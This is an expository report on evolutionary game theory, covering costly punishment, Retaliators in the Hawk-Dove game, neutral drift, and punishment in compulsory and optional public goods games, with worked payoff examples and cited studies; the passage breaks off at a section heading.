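# Punishment and Cooperation in Evolutionary Games

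## Punishment, evolving populations and the meaning of evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how behaviors spread or die out in a population. Each individual follows a strategy, a fixed rule for how to act when it meets others, and each participant in a meeting receives a payoff that depends on what all of them did. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. Payoffs may represent offspring, who inherit their parents' strategies through genes, or visible success, which leads others to copy the strategies of those who do well. In either case, individuals don't need to reason about the game.

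Punishment has been part of the field from the beginning. The field took shape when Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of one species seldom kill each other when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not strike a rival that has turned its unprotected side. Maynard Smith and Price showed that such restraint, which biologists had usually explained by its benefit to the species, can benefit the individual, provided that the animal punishes escalation by fighting back.

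The same reasoning extends from fighting to cooperation in general. In this report, a cooperator contributes or helps but never punishes, a defector takes the benefits and contributes nothing, and a punisher contributes and also punishes defectors. Punishers may deter defectors, but this does not mean that punishers can become common in the first place, or that they will stay common once the defectors are gone.

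### Two games in which cooperation is costly

The standard model of cooperation between two players is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each earn R, two defectors each earn P, and when a cooperator meets a defector the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S, with T > R > P > S. (P originally stood for "punishment", but players in this game cannot punish each other.) A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Yet two defectors each earn less than they would if both cooperated.

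In a simple version of the game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players may put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players, including those who did not contribute. If k players contribute, everyone receives rk/n, and the contributors end up with 1 less than the others. A contributor gets back only r/n of its unit, so whenever r lies between 1 and n, contributing is good for the group and bad for the contributor. In a group of five with r = 3, full contribution leaves each player with 2. If one player stops contributing, that player receives a fifth of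 a pot of 12, which is 2.4, while the other four drop to 1.4. With n = 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Paying to harm and refusing to help

The word "punishment" covers two different responses to a defector, and results about one often fail for the other.

In costly punishment, the punisher gives something up to make the defector worse off. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, Armao (2009) models this by adding a second round to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player may pay a fee α to impose a fine β on a defector. A costly punisher who meets a defector gets −c − α, because it cooperates at cost c, receives nothing in return, and then pays the fee. The defector gets b − β, the benefit of the punisher's cooperation minus the fine. Two punishers each get b − c, since neither defects, and two defectors each get 0.

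The alternative is to refuse to cooperate with a defector the next time they meet, as tit-for-tat does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying the opponent's last move. The defector loses the benefit b, and the player who refuses saves c. Economists and biologists usually call this reciprocity, and Armao treats it as an explanation of cooperation separate from costly punishment.

The difference in cost affects which strategies spread. After a defection, a costly punisher is worse off than a cooperator who does nothing, so cooperators can become second-order free riders, who benefit from punishment without bearing its cost. A player who withholds help is better off in that round than a cooperator who keeps helping the defector. But withholding help has no effect when strangers meet only once, because the defector has already left with the benefit. It also works badly in the public goods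 game, where a player can withhold its contribution only from the whole group. A fine, by contrast, can be imposed on a single offender, even after a single encounter.

### How strategies spread

For a very large population in which individuals meet at random, the standard description is the replicator equation. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that follows strategy i, πᵢ for the average payoff of that strategy, and π̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

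dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. If a tenth of the population earns 3 while the average is 2, that tenth grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Payoffs usually change as the shares change, so a strategy that spreads when rare may stop spreading when common. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort games between two strategies into four cases. One strategy may win from any starting point; either may win if it starts common enough; each may grow when rare, so that the two coexist; or both may always earn the same, so that selection favours neither.

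The replicator equation has no way to bring in a strategy that nobody follows, since a share of zero stays at zero. Mutation supplies the missing strategies. A simple form supposes that individuals abandon their strategy at a small rate μ and pick one of the m available strategies with equal odds:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄) + μ (1/m − xᵢ).

The added term pulls every strategy's share towards 1/m. A small μ makes little difference to the outcome when payoffs differ clearly, but mutation may be the only force acting on two strategies that earn the same.

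Real populations are finite, and in them luck matters too. A strategy can rise or fall because a few individuals happened to leave more copies, which is neutral drift when the payoffs are equal. The useful quantity is then the fixation probability: the chance that a single mutant's strategy ends up held by the whole population. Suppose that one individual changes strategy at a time. When there are j mutants, let γⱼ be the probability that their number falls by one, divided by the probability that it rises by one. In a population of N, the fixation probability is

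ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the sum runs on until its last term multiplies all N − 1 of the γs. For a neutral mutant every γ equals 1, the denominator has N terms, and ρ is 1/N. That is the yardstick for everything else. In a population of 100, a neutral mutant takes over one time in a hundred. A mutant whose fitness is always 10 per cent above the residents' takes over about nine times in a hundred, so even then ten out of eleven such mutants disappear by chance.

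### Invading, resisting and taking over

A claim that punishment "evolves" can mean that punishers invade, resist invasion, or take over. Punishers invade if they increase from a very small share of the population. They resist invasion if, once common, they keep a rare newcomer from increasing. They take over if they come to make up more than half of the population, or if they hold the population more than half of the time when mutation keeps disturbing it. In Armao's game, which has only costly punishers and defectors, the answer differs for each meaning.

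Costly punishers cannot invade a population of defectors. A lone punisher earns −c − α, while the defectors around it earn 0. Raising the fine does not help, because it lowers the payoff of the few defectors who meet the punisher but does not raise the punisher's own payoff.

Punishers can resist defectors if the fine β is greater than c, which is what a defector saves by not helping. A lone defector among punishers earns b − β, while the punishers earn b − c from each other. The fee for punishing doesn't affect this condition, because when nearly everyone is a punisher there is almost nobody to punish.

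The share of punishers grows when it is above the threshold (α + c)/(α + β) and shrinks when it is below. When the cost of helping c and the fee α are both 1, the threshold is two thirds for a fine β of 2 and two fifths for a fine of 4.

Whether punishers take over depends on how often chance carries the population across the threshold in each direction. Traulsen and Hauert show that if mutations are rare, everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time, and more often the one with the higher fixation probability against the other. In a common model of imitation, a player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and is more likely to copy the other the better the other has done. In a large population, which strategy has the higher fixation probability then depends on whether the threshold is above or below one half. Punishers hold the population most of the time if β is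 greater than 2c + α. In the example, established punishers resist defectors if the fine exceeds 1, but punishers are absent most of the time unless it exceeds 3.

A population of defectors can change to punishers only if chance alone carries it against selection as far as the threshold. The expected wait for this grows very quickly with population size, so in a large population the starting point, rather than the long-run answer, may determine what anyone observes.

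### Equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability

The definitions of stability all concern resistance to invasion by other strategies, but they differ in how they treat payoff ties. E(J, I) denotes the payoff to a player using strategy J against an opponent using I.

Strategy I is a Nash equilibrium if E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I) for every strategy J, which means that no one can gain by being the only player to switch. If the inequality is strict for every J other than I, then I is a strict Nash equilibrium. In Armao's game, defecting is always a strict Nash equilibrium, and so is punishing when the fine exceeds the cost of helping.

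A Nash equilibrium leaves open what happens when a mutant does exactly as well as the residents. Suppose that a small share ε of the population switches to J. The residents then earn (1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J) and the mutants earn (1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J). When ε is tiny, the first term settles the comparison unless the two first terms are equal. If they are equal, the rare meetings with mutants decide. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that wins the comparison against every possible mutant. For every J other than I,

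either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

For residents to be evolutionarily stable, a mutant that ties with them must do worse against its own kind than the residents do against it. Adami and Hintze (2012) conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that beating an opponent head to head is not enough. A strategy that becomes common mostly meets itself, so it stops spreading if it does badly against itself.

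Neutral stability weakens the last inequality to E(I, J) ≥ E(J, J), so a mutant can earn exactly what the residents earn in every meeting. Selection neither increases nor decreases such a mutant's share of the population, which can drift at random.

Neutral drift can be harmful because it changes the population that the next mutant meets. Suppose that J is a neutral mutant against I, and that a third strategy K cannot invade a population of I alone because E(K, I) < E(I, I). When J has drifted up to a share d, the average payoff of K is (1 − d)E(K, I) + dE(K, J). If this exceeds the residents' average payoff for some value of d, K can invade once J reaches that share. Van Veelen introduced this idea of indirect invasion in 2012. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes resistance to all indirect invasions as a requirement weaker than evolutionary stability but stronger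 than neutral stability.

These static tests agree only partly with the replicator equation. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, proved that an ESS is always an attractor, a state to which the population returns after any small enough disturbance. But an attractor need not be an ESS. Zeeman gives a game with three strategies in which a mixed population spirals back to its balance point after a disturbance, even though one mutant initially has a small advantage there. That mutant's growth favours another strategy, which removes the advantage. A strategy that fails the ESS test may therefore still be stable, so its dynamics need checking as well.

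### Retaliators among Hawks and Doves

The classic test case is a contest over a prize. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea that retaliation can make ritual fighting stable, and recalled inventing the Hawk-Dove game himself, in Chicago during the Vietnam War. A Hawk always fights. A Dove shares the prize with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. A Retaliator fights Hawks but behaves as a Dove towards Doves and other Retaliators.

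Let the prize be worth V and the injury cost C. Two fighters each have an even chance of winning and an even chance of injury, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. Two peaceful players each earn V/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and leaves it nothing. With V = 2 and C = 4, the values that Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, use, the payoffs to the player named on the left are:

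| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Retaliation here is costly punishment. Against a Hawk, a Dove retreats and gets 0, whereas a Retaliator fights and gets −1. Fighting back therefore lowers the Retaliator's payoff by 1 and the Hawk's by 3, from 2 to −1.

Everyone playing Retaliator is a Nash equilibrium, because against a Retaliator a Hawk earns −1 and a Dove earns 1, the same as another Retaliator. Since Doves tie, the second condition for an ESS applies, and a Retaliator must earn more against a Dove than another Dove does. Both earn 1, so Retaliator is neutrally stable but not an ESS.

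The share of Doves can now drift, because Doves and Retaliators behave identically when there are no Hawks. Under the replicator equation, the two coexist in any proportion. Let d be the share of Doves and 1 − d the share of Retaliators. A rare Hawk earns 2d − (1 − d), or 3d − 1, while the residents all earn 1. Hawks therefore invade when 3d − 1 > 1, which means Doves make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that share, a Hawk meets too many Retaliators to do better than the residents.

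Once Hawks are growing, Retaliators decline relative to Doves, because fighting back against Hawks lowers their payoff. The population ends as half Hawks and half Doves, with an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 1 in the peaceful population. It does not return to peace, because a rare Retaliator in that mixture earns 0 on average (−1 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove), while Hawks and Doves both earn 0.5. The mixture is the game's only ESS. Retaliators could invade a population made up entirely of Hawks, because a lone Retaliator ties with the Hawks at −1, and any two Retaliators that meet earn 1 each.

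Even a failed invasion by Hawks weakens the population's defence against later ones. Suppose that Doves and Retaliators each make up about half of the population and a group of Hawks amounting to 1 per cent arrives. The Hawks die out, but by then the ratio of Retaliators to Doves has fallen by about 2 per cent. In the replicator equation with occasional arrivals of Hawks, nothing restores that ratio.

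Continual mutation has the same effect in a more regular form. With the mutation term given earlier, if Hawks, Doves and Retaliators are equally likely to appear as mutants and the rate μ is very small, a few Hawks are always present, since new ones arrive as old ones die out. These Hawks burden only Retaliators. Mutation also pulls the shares of Doves and Retaliators towards equality. The two pressures balance only if the share of Doves, d, satisfies 5d² − 6d + 2 = 0. This equation has no real solution, so d climbs until it passes two thirds and Hawks invade. A lower mutation rate delays this but does not prevent it. If instead Hawk mutants arise less than about 17 per cent as often as each of the other two types, the pressures do balance, with Doves at between 50 and 59 per cent, and a peaceful mixture that starts with few enough Doves persists.

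In a finite population, chance alone can make Doves common enough for Hawks to profit, which takes about 67 Doves in a population of 100. The descendants of a single Dove among 99 Retaliators have about a 1 in 67 chance of reaching that number. Over many such mutants, the descendants of at least one will almost certainly reach it.

### The original simulation and later versions of the game

The three-strategy table is a simplification that came after 1973. Maynard Smith and Price had simulated contests as exchanges of moves, each of which was harmless, dangerous or a retreat. A dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious injury. Contestants gained 60 points for winning and up to 20 for finishing early, and lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. These were Mouse (later called Dove),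 Hawk, Retaliator, Bully and Prober-Retaliator. Bully attacks passive opponents and backs down from those that fight. Prober-Retaliator is usually peaceful but occasionally attacks, and keeps attacking if it meets no resistance.

In Maynard Smith and Price's original paper, Retaliators and Mice both averaged 29.0 against Retaliators, ahead of Prober-Retaliators at 26.9, Bullies at 11.9 and Hawks at −18.1. They called Retaliator an ESS because no strategy did better against it. But Retaliator does not meet the exact definition they gave later in the same paper, because Retaliators also earned 29.0 against Mice, the same as Mice earned against each other.

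Maynard Smith and Price saw that the frequency of Mice mattered. A Prober-Retaliator averages 56.7 against a Mouse, so once Mice exceed 7 per cent of a mixture of Mice and Retaliators, it earns more than the residents' 29.0. On the same figures, Bullies can enter at about 25 per cent Mice and Hawks at about 48 per cent. The 7 per cent limit is easy to reach in nature because, as they remark, young, sick and injured animals behave like Mice whatever their genes. They expected Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators to make up most of the population in either case, so in their model drift first produces a somewhat more aggressive punisher, not a collapse into open fighting.

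Any small difference in payoffs breaks an exact tie, and later versions of the game favour either Retaliator or Dove. Suppose first that when a Retaliator meets a Dove, the Retaliator earns 1 + e and the Dove earns 1 − e, for some small positive e, perhaps because the Retaliator occasionally presses an advantage. Doves then do worse than Retaliators in a population of Retaliators, drift stops, and Retaliator becomes an ESS. The mixture of Hawks and Doves also remains an ESS, because a Retaliator there earns only e/2, while Hawks and Doves each earn 0.5. The population's initial mix of strategies determines which ESS it reaches.

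Suppose instead that staying ready to fight reduces a Retaliator's payoff by a small amount e, so that it earns 1 − e against both Doves and other Retaliators. Doves earn 1 against both, so Retaliator is not even a Nash equilibrium. Doves invade without drift, and Hawks invade after them.

Errors in carrying out a strategy can have the same effect. Kleshnina and colleagues let players sometimes perform a different action from the one they chose, and varied a competence parameter from 0, a starting level with frequent mistakes, to 1, where everyone acts as intended. Below one third, Hawk was an ESS. Between one third and 1, Doves displaced Retaliators, and the population settled on a mix of Hawks and Doves. The exact tie returned only at perfect competence. Their pattern of errors was arbitrary, and another might favour Retaliators, but the example shows that even very small mistakes can break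 the tie.

When there are more strategies, removing the tie can create a new rival to Retaliators. Zeeman found that in the original contest with four strategies, Retaliator was only a weak attractor. Changing the payoffs to make the outcome insensitive to further small changes turned Retaliator into a proper attractor, but it also created a competing one, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Zeeman thought pecking orders might have originated in this mixture.

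*Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) keeps the tie and applies the replicator equation to all five strategies. Retaliators win when the prize is worth more than the time spent contesting it, but Mice then drift in until Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators can enter. The population may then return to Retaliators, restarting the cycle. The problem disappears only when the prize is worth less than the time spent, and the stable population is then a mixture of Retaliators and Bullies.

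## Costly punishers in a one-shot group

In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks can invade a population of Retaliators once Doves, who never fight back, drift to a large enough share. Costly punishers in the public goods game are vulnerable in the same way, since defectors can invade once cooperators who don't punish drift to a large enough share.

In the basic model, a random group of n strangers plays the public goods game once. After the pot pays out, each punisher fines every defector in the group β, at a fee of α per defector. Players cannot stay out of the group, fine contributors or profit directly from punishing. Allowing any of these would change the outcome.

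The argument that neither punishment nor cooperation can last has four premises:

- Defectors earn more than cooperators unless there are enough punishers around.
- Cooperators earn more than punishers whenever a defector is present.
- Cooperators and punishers earn the same when no defector is present.
- Mutation keeps producing all three types.

Cooperators gradually accumulate in a population of punishers because selection does not remove them. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter defectors, and defectors take over. Neither cooperators nor punishers can then invade, so universal defection is an ESS, while universal punishment is only neutrally stable.

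### The two thresholds

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses an example with groups of five, r = 3, a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1. A contributor gets back three fifths of its own unit, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. One punisher in a group with four defectors loses that 0.4 and pays four fees, ending at −1.6. Each defector receives 0.6 from the pot and pays a fine of 1, ending at −0.4. If the group instead has one defector and four punishers, the defector receives 2.4 from the pot and pays 4 in fines, ending at −1.6, while each punisher earns 1.1.

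To find out which strategy spreads, let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers in a very large population. A player's four partners include 4y defectors and 4z punishers on average. All three types receive the same amount from their partners' contributions, so that amount drops out of the comparison. What remains, following the payoffs in Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, is:

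| Strategy | Payoff, leaving out the part common to all |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | −0.4 |
| Defector | −4z |
| Punisher | −0.4 − 1.2y |

Suppose first that there are only defectors and punishers, so that y = 1 − z. Punishers earn more than defectors if −0.4 − 1.2(1 − z) > −4z, which simplifies to 5.2z > 1.6. They therefore grow only when they make up more than about 31 per cent of the population. For other values the threshold is

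z = [(1 − r/n) + (n − 1)α] / [(n − 1)(α + β)].

In a group of two, this threshold is the same as in Armao's game, with 1 − r/n as the cost of helping. A higher fine or a lower fee reduces the threshold but, as in that game, never to zero.

Now suppose that punishers have taken over the population and cooperators have begun to mix with them. A rare defector does better than both if −4z > −0.4, that is, if punishers make up less than 10 per cent of the population. As in Armao's game, the fee does not affect this threshold. In general, the threshold share of punishers is (1 − r/n) / [(n − 1)β].

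Punishers can thus fall well below the share they needed to get established before defectors start to spread. At a share between the two thresholds, such as 20 per cent, punishers keep defectors out of a population of contributors but would lose to a population of defectors. A lower fee narrows the gap. With a fee of 0.03 and a fine of 0.5, the values Sasaki and Uchida used, the thresholds are about 25 and 20 per cent.

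### How the punishers disappear

In a finite population, chance alone can bring punishers below the lower threshold. If one of 100 punishers mutates into a cooperator and no defectors are present, the cooperator's descendants have a 1 in 90 chance of growing to 90 players, at which point a defector can profit. Hauert and colleagues simulated 100 players with the payoffs above and a mutation in 1% of updates. Defectors took over in the long run even when everyone started as a punisher.

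Defectors speed up this loss even when they fail to spread. While defectors are present, punishers pay fees and cooperators do not, so Sasaki and Uchida conclude that each elimination of defectors reduces the punishers' share. Under the replicator equation, if half the population are punishers and defectors making up 1 per cent of the population arrive and are eliminated, the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls by about 0.75 per cent. If only a fifth are punishers, it falls by 3 per cent, because the defectors take longer to eliminate. Roughly 120 such arrivals reduce punishers from half the population to a tenth.

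Punishers do even worse when players make mistakes. Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, assume that players who mean to contribute sometimes fail to do so. Punishers then have someone to punish even when no player follows the defecting strategy, so cooperators always do better than punishers. In the five-player example, a mistake rate of 1 per cent lowers each punisher's payoff by 0.012 per game. This loss is small, but it always works against punishers, whereas drift can go in either direction.

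### Punishing those who do not punish

Second-order free riders would disappear if failing to punish were itself costly. The classic treatment is Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). In their model, players with a "moralistic" strategy contribute, punish non-contributors, and punish anyone who fails to punish a non-contributor or a non-punisher.

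Such a rule is stable once everyone follows it. In the five-player example, a player who contributes but refuses to punish a defector saves 0.3. If the other three players are moralists, they fine that player a total of 3. Anyone who refuses to fine that player faces the same penalty, so no one gains at any level by being the only one to stop following the rule.

The reasoning doesn't depend on contributing being good for the group. If the rule told everyone to burn 1 unit instead of putting it into the pot, everyone would earn −1, and a lone dissenter would save the unit but pay four fines, ending at −4. Any behavior can persist as long as the fines for deviating add up to more than the behavior costs, which is why the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper includes "(or anything else)". Second-order punishment can therefore explain why a norm persists, but not why groups should have useful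 norms rather than pointless ones. It also doesn't help a norm become common, because a rare moralist in a population of defectors has to punish almost everyone.

The claim that the norm is stable is also doubtful when nobody defects. A cooperator who would never punish then behaves exactly like a punisher, so second-order punishment has nothing to act on and cooperators can drift in as before. In Hauert and colleagues' model, punishers can therefore fine non-punishers only in groups that contain a defector. Varying these second-order fines from zero up to the strength of the ordinary fines made surprisingly little difference. When mutations are rare, the population seldom contains cooperators, defectors and punishers at the same time, so punishers rarely see who fails to punish.

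How much this objection matters depends on how rare defectors are. Suppose mutation keeps a few of them in a large population, so that a group occasionally contains exactly one. With full second-order fines, a cooperator in that group loses 3z on average to the punishers among the three remaining players. A punisher in the same position loses 0.3 for punishing the defector and 0.9(1 − z) on average for punishing the cooperators. The cooperator loses more whenever punishers make up over about 31 per cent of the population. Above that share, defectors help to keep cooperators out, which is the reverse of their effect under ordinary punishment. The objection is therefore strongest for small populations that often go long periods without defectors.

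There is little evidence that people punish non-punishers. Hauert and colleagues noted in 2007 that experiments seemed to show no such punishment, and Sasaki and Uchida call it rare.

One way around the problem is to collect the cost of punishment in advance. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) models punishers who pay into a sanctioning institution before the game, whether or not there are any offenders. Anyone who does not pay is then easy to identify, even when everyone contributes to the public good. A population of punishers resists invasion by cooperators if the fine for not paying exceeds each punisher's share of the institution's cost. It resists defectors if their fine exceeds that share plus the cost of contributing. Cooperators can then no longer drift in, but universal defection is also stable, so the institution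 still needs many supporters at the start.

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) keep punishment between individuals but change how strategies spread. They doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end, and write that this regress "seems like a mathematical trick". In their model, people mostly copy whoever earns more but also give some weight to copying whatever is common. Without punishment, cooperation would last only if this conformism had more than half of the total weight, which they think implausible because no new practice could then spread.

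Punishment greatly lowers the weight on conformism that is needed. If nearly everyone contributes, punishers only have to punish occasional mistakes, so they earn almost as much as cooperators who don't punish. The weight needed to keep punishment common is roughly the mistake rate multiplied by the ratio of fee to fine. For a mistake rate of 1 per cent and a fee 0.3 times the fine, this is about 0.3 per cent. The weight needed for punishing non-punishers is smaller still, since two people must err before anyone has to act. However weak conformism is, it can keep the last stage of punishment stable if there are enough stages, and the number needed is finite. Each stage then makes it worthwhile to punish at the stage before.

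The drawback of this solution is that conformism favours whatever is already common, including defection. Henrich and Boyd can explain why an established norm of punishment persists, but they need something else, such as competition between groups, to explain how it spreads.

### When mutation brings in all three types

Mutation brings in punishers as well as the defectors and cooperators that the case for instability relies on. The replicator equation with the mutation term μ(1/3 − xᵢ) shows whether the new punishers are enough to make up for the losses.

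When μ is very small, mutation replaces defectors as they die out, which keeps them at a tiny share of the population. The fees for punishing them reduce the share of punishers, z, while mutation pulls punishers and cooperators towards equal shares. In the five-player example, these two pressures balance when 17z² − 9z + 1 = 0, which gives z = 0.37 and z = 0.16. The population settles at about 37 per cent punishers and 63 per cent cooperators, provided that punishers do not start below 16 per cent. Retaliators had no such balance when all mutants were equally likely. The four premises alone therefore do not make cooperation collapse in an infinite population.

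However, the balance disappears if defectors make up more than 40 per cent of mutants, with the rest divided equally between cooperators and punishers. It also disappears if players make mistakes in contributing at more than about a fifth of the mutation rate, because the cost of punishing those mistakes then removes punishers faster than mutation adds them. In Hauert and colleagues' simulation, which has a population of 100 and one mutation per hundred updates, there are too few mutants to keep the punishers from falling below the threshold by chance.

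The assumption that all mutants are equally likely is especially questionable. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced it with other plausible patterns, in which some strategies are easier to reach by mutation than others. They found less cooperation than under the standard assumption in both the public goods game with punishment and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

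### Oscillations near the threshold

Players can also cooperate or punish only some of the time. In *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010), each of 1,024 individuals carries two genes, one for its probability of contributing and one for its probability of punishing. Each individual plays with four others. After every round, 2 per cent of the population dies, and offspring of more successful players replace them. A mutation replaces a probability with a random number between 0 and 1. Hintze and Adami ran this for 500,000 rounds, then traced the ancestry of one survivor to find the strategies that lasted.

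They divide each fine by the number of partners, so a defector surrounded by punishers loses β in total. If ρ is the share of punishers, a defector expects to lose βρ and a contributor loses 1 − r/n. Contributing pays when

r > n(1 − βρ).

This is the condition behind the 10 per cent threshold, solved for r instead of the share of punishers. With groups of five and β = 0.8, players contribute only if r exceeds 5 when nobody punishes, or 3 when players punish half the time.

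Under this formula, more frequent punishment lowers the r that cooperation needs. When r is just high enough for cooperation to begin, punishing is advantageous and becomes more frequent, so cooperation spreads quickly and defectors nearly vanish. With almost nobody left to punish, the punishment gene drifts at random. If the average probability of punishing falls too low (below a quarter at r = 4, for instance), the required r rises above the actual one and defectors return. Punishing is then useful again, and the cycle can restart.

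Hintze and Adami concluded that near the critical r, cooperation and defection should alternate and that "no strategy is ever stable". In 2010 this was a prediction from the formula, and they left the dynamics near the critical point for later work. Their averages were consistent with the prediction. The mean probability of punishing never exceeded one half, which is also the average for a gene not under selection, so they found no sign that constant punishment could last. The conclusion holds only near the critical r. At r = 3, defection won for nearly all combinations of fee and fine, and above r = 5 players get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

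In the follow-up, *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, Hintze and Adami (2012) tested how much the population's history matters. They slowly raised r from a low value and then lowered it again, with a fee of 0.2 and a fine of 0.8, both again divided by the number of partners. Cooperation lasted until r fell to about 4.15, but when r was rising, defection persisted well above that value. The same lag appeared without punishment but was much smaller.

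Punishing is a burden to punishers when they are rare. A lone punisher among defectors earns r/5 − 1 − 0.2, which is positive only if r exceeds 6. Defectors can therefore resist players who always punish even between r = 5 and r = 6, where contributing is profitable. Once such punishers fill the population, they can keep defectors out all the way down to r = 1. In practice, defectors are protected only up to r = 5, because cooperators who do not punish can invade above that value.

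### Frequent random exploration

Genetic mutations are rare, but people often try something new for no obvious reason. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) note that about 20 per cent of participants in public goods experiments without punishment cooperate, although defecting pays better. They therefore studied mutation rates far above the usual ones. In their simulations, they kept the payoffs of the five-player example and a population of 100, and varied the mutation rate μ from 0.0001 to 1.

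In this model, a player always copies a randomly chosen other player if that player has earned more, however small the difference. Cooperators therefore replace punishers just as fast when there is one defector as when there are fifty. This removes the balance at 37 per cent punishers, which depended on the cost of punishing being small when defectors are rare. As μ approaches zero, the only stable outcome is universal defection. When μ is around 0.2, there is a second stable point near universal cooperation. When μ is 0.5, there is only one stable point, where cooperators are the most common type.

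The 10 per cent threshold explains most of this. Because a fraction μ of updates is random, each of the three strategies makes up at least μ/3 of the population on average. Once μ exceeds 0.3, punishers always make up more than 10 per cent, so defectors always earn less than cooperators. At μ = 0.5, punishers make up at least a sixth of the population, and a defector loses at least 0.67 to fines on average while saving 0.4 by defecting.

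Exploration therefore helps punishers reduce defection, but it does not make them the most common strategy. It also keeps defectors present, so at μ = 0.5 each punisher pays at least 0.2 per game in fees that cooperators avoid. Traulsen and colleagues found punishers barely more common than defectors, while cooperators gained the most. The copying rule may matter here, since Hauert and colleagues, who made the chance of copying rise gradually with the payoff, reported that punishers could prevail in this game at high mutation rates.

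Some of the cooperation at high μ comes directly from random choice. If all updates were random, two thirds of the population would contribute, because two of the three strategies do. But random choice can't account for the whole effect, since defectors outnumbered cooperators at every mutation rate Traulsen and colleagues tried when they left punishers out. A more serious limitation is that at μ = 0.5, half of all changes in strategy have nothing to do with payoffs, and the model doesn't explain why people would behave like that or keep doing so.

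Intermediate mutation rates favour cooperation less than the stable points suggest. Kaiping and colleagues used a similar model with mistakes to calculate how often a finite population is in each possible state. At low and intermediate rates, universal defection was at least ten times as likely as any other single state, even where more starting points led to the cooperative equilibrium. The population spent most of its time near the cooperative equilibrium only at high rates.

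More mutation can also hinder cooperation. Hintze and Adami compared rates of 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent and found that higher rates raised the r that cooperation needed. They had expected extra defectors to provoke more punishment and make cooperation easier, but other effects of mutation outweighed this. These rates are far below 0.3, so random arrivals alone cannot keep punishers above the threshold, but they provide a constant supply of defectors. Frequent mutation can also destroy an advantage that contributors have when players interact only with their neighbours. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), frequent mutation had much the same effect as thoroughly mixing the population, which favoured defectors.

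## Groups that players may decline to join

In the compulsory game, contributors cannot invade a population of defectors, even though the defectors earn nothing. A player who could leave the group for a small independent income would earn more than either the defectors or a lone contributor among them.

The optional public goods game lets players decline to join. A random group of n players is invited to play. Those who decline, the non-participants, earn a fixed payoff σ whatever the others do. Those who accept play as before but share the pot only among themselves. If just one player accepts, there is no game, and that player also earns σ. The fixed payoff is higher than what defectors earn in a group of defectors and lower than what contributors earn in a group of contributors, so 0 < σ < r − 1. Hauert and colleagues compare non-participants to people who collect mushrooms instead of joining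 a collective hunt. In their five-player example, r is 3 and σ is 1, so players earn 2 each if all five contribute, 0 each if all five defect, and 1 if they decline to join.

### How punishers get in

Without punishment, defectors invade cooperators, as in the compulsory game. Non-participants then invade the defectors, because staying out earns 1 and playing among defectors earns 0. Once nearly everyone stays out, the few who still want to play usually find themselves in groups of two. A contributor in a group of two gets back half of its tripled unit, or 1.5, which is more than it put in. If the partner contributes, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector 1.5. If the partner defects, a cooperator earns 0.5 and a defector 0. Cooperators therefore spread and groups grow, until more than three players usually take part and defecting again earns more than contributing.

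Traulsen and Hauert liken this cycle, in which cooperation keeps returning but never lasts, to rock-paper-scissors. They report that behavioral experiments have confirmed the cycle.

Punishers can enter when non-participants fill the population. A lone punisher has no one to play with and earns 1 like everyone else. If a second punisher appears, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet. With no defectors around, neither loses any payoff to punishing, so punishers spread as easily as cooperators. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in a commentary on the work of Hauert and colleagues, called this account the "first cogent answer" to the question of how punishment becomes established.

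### The long-run shares

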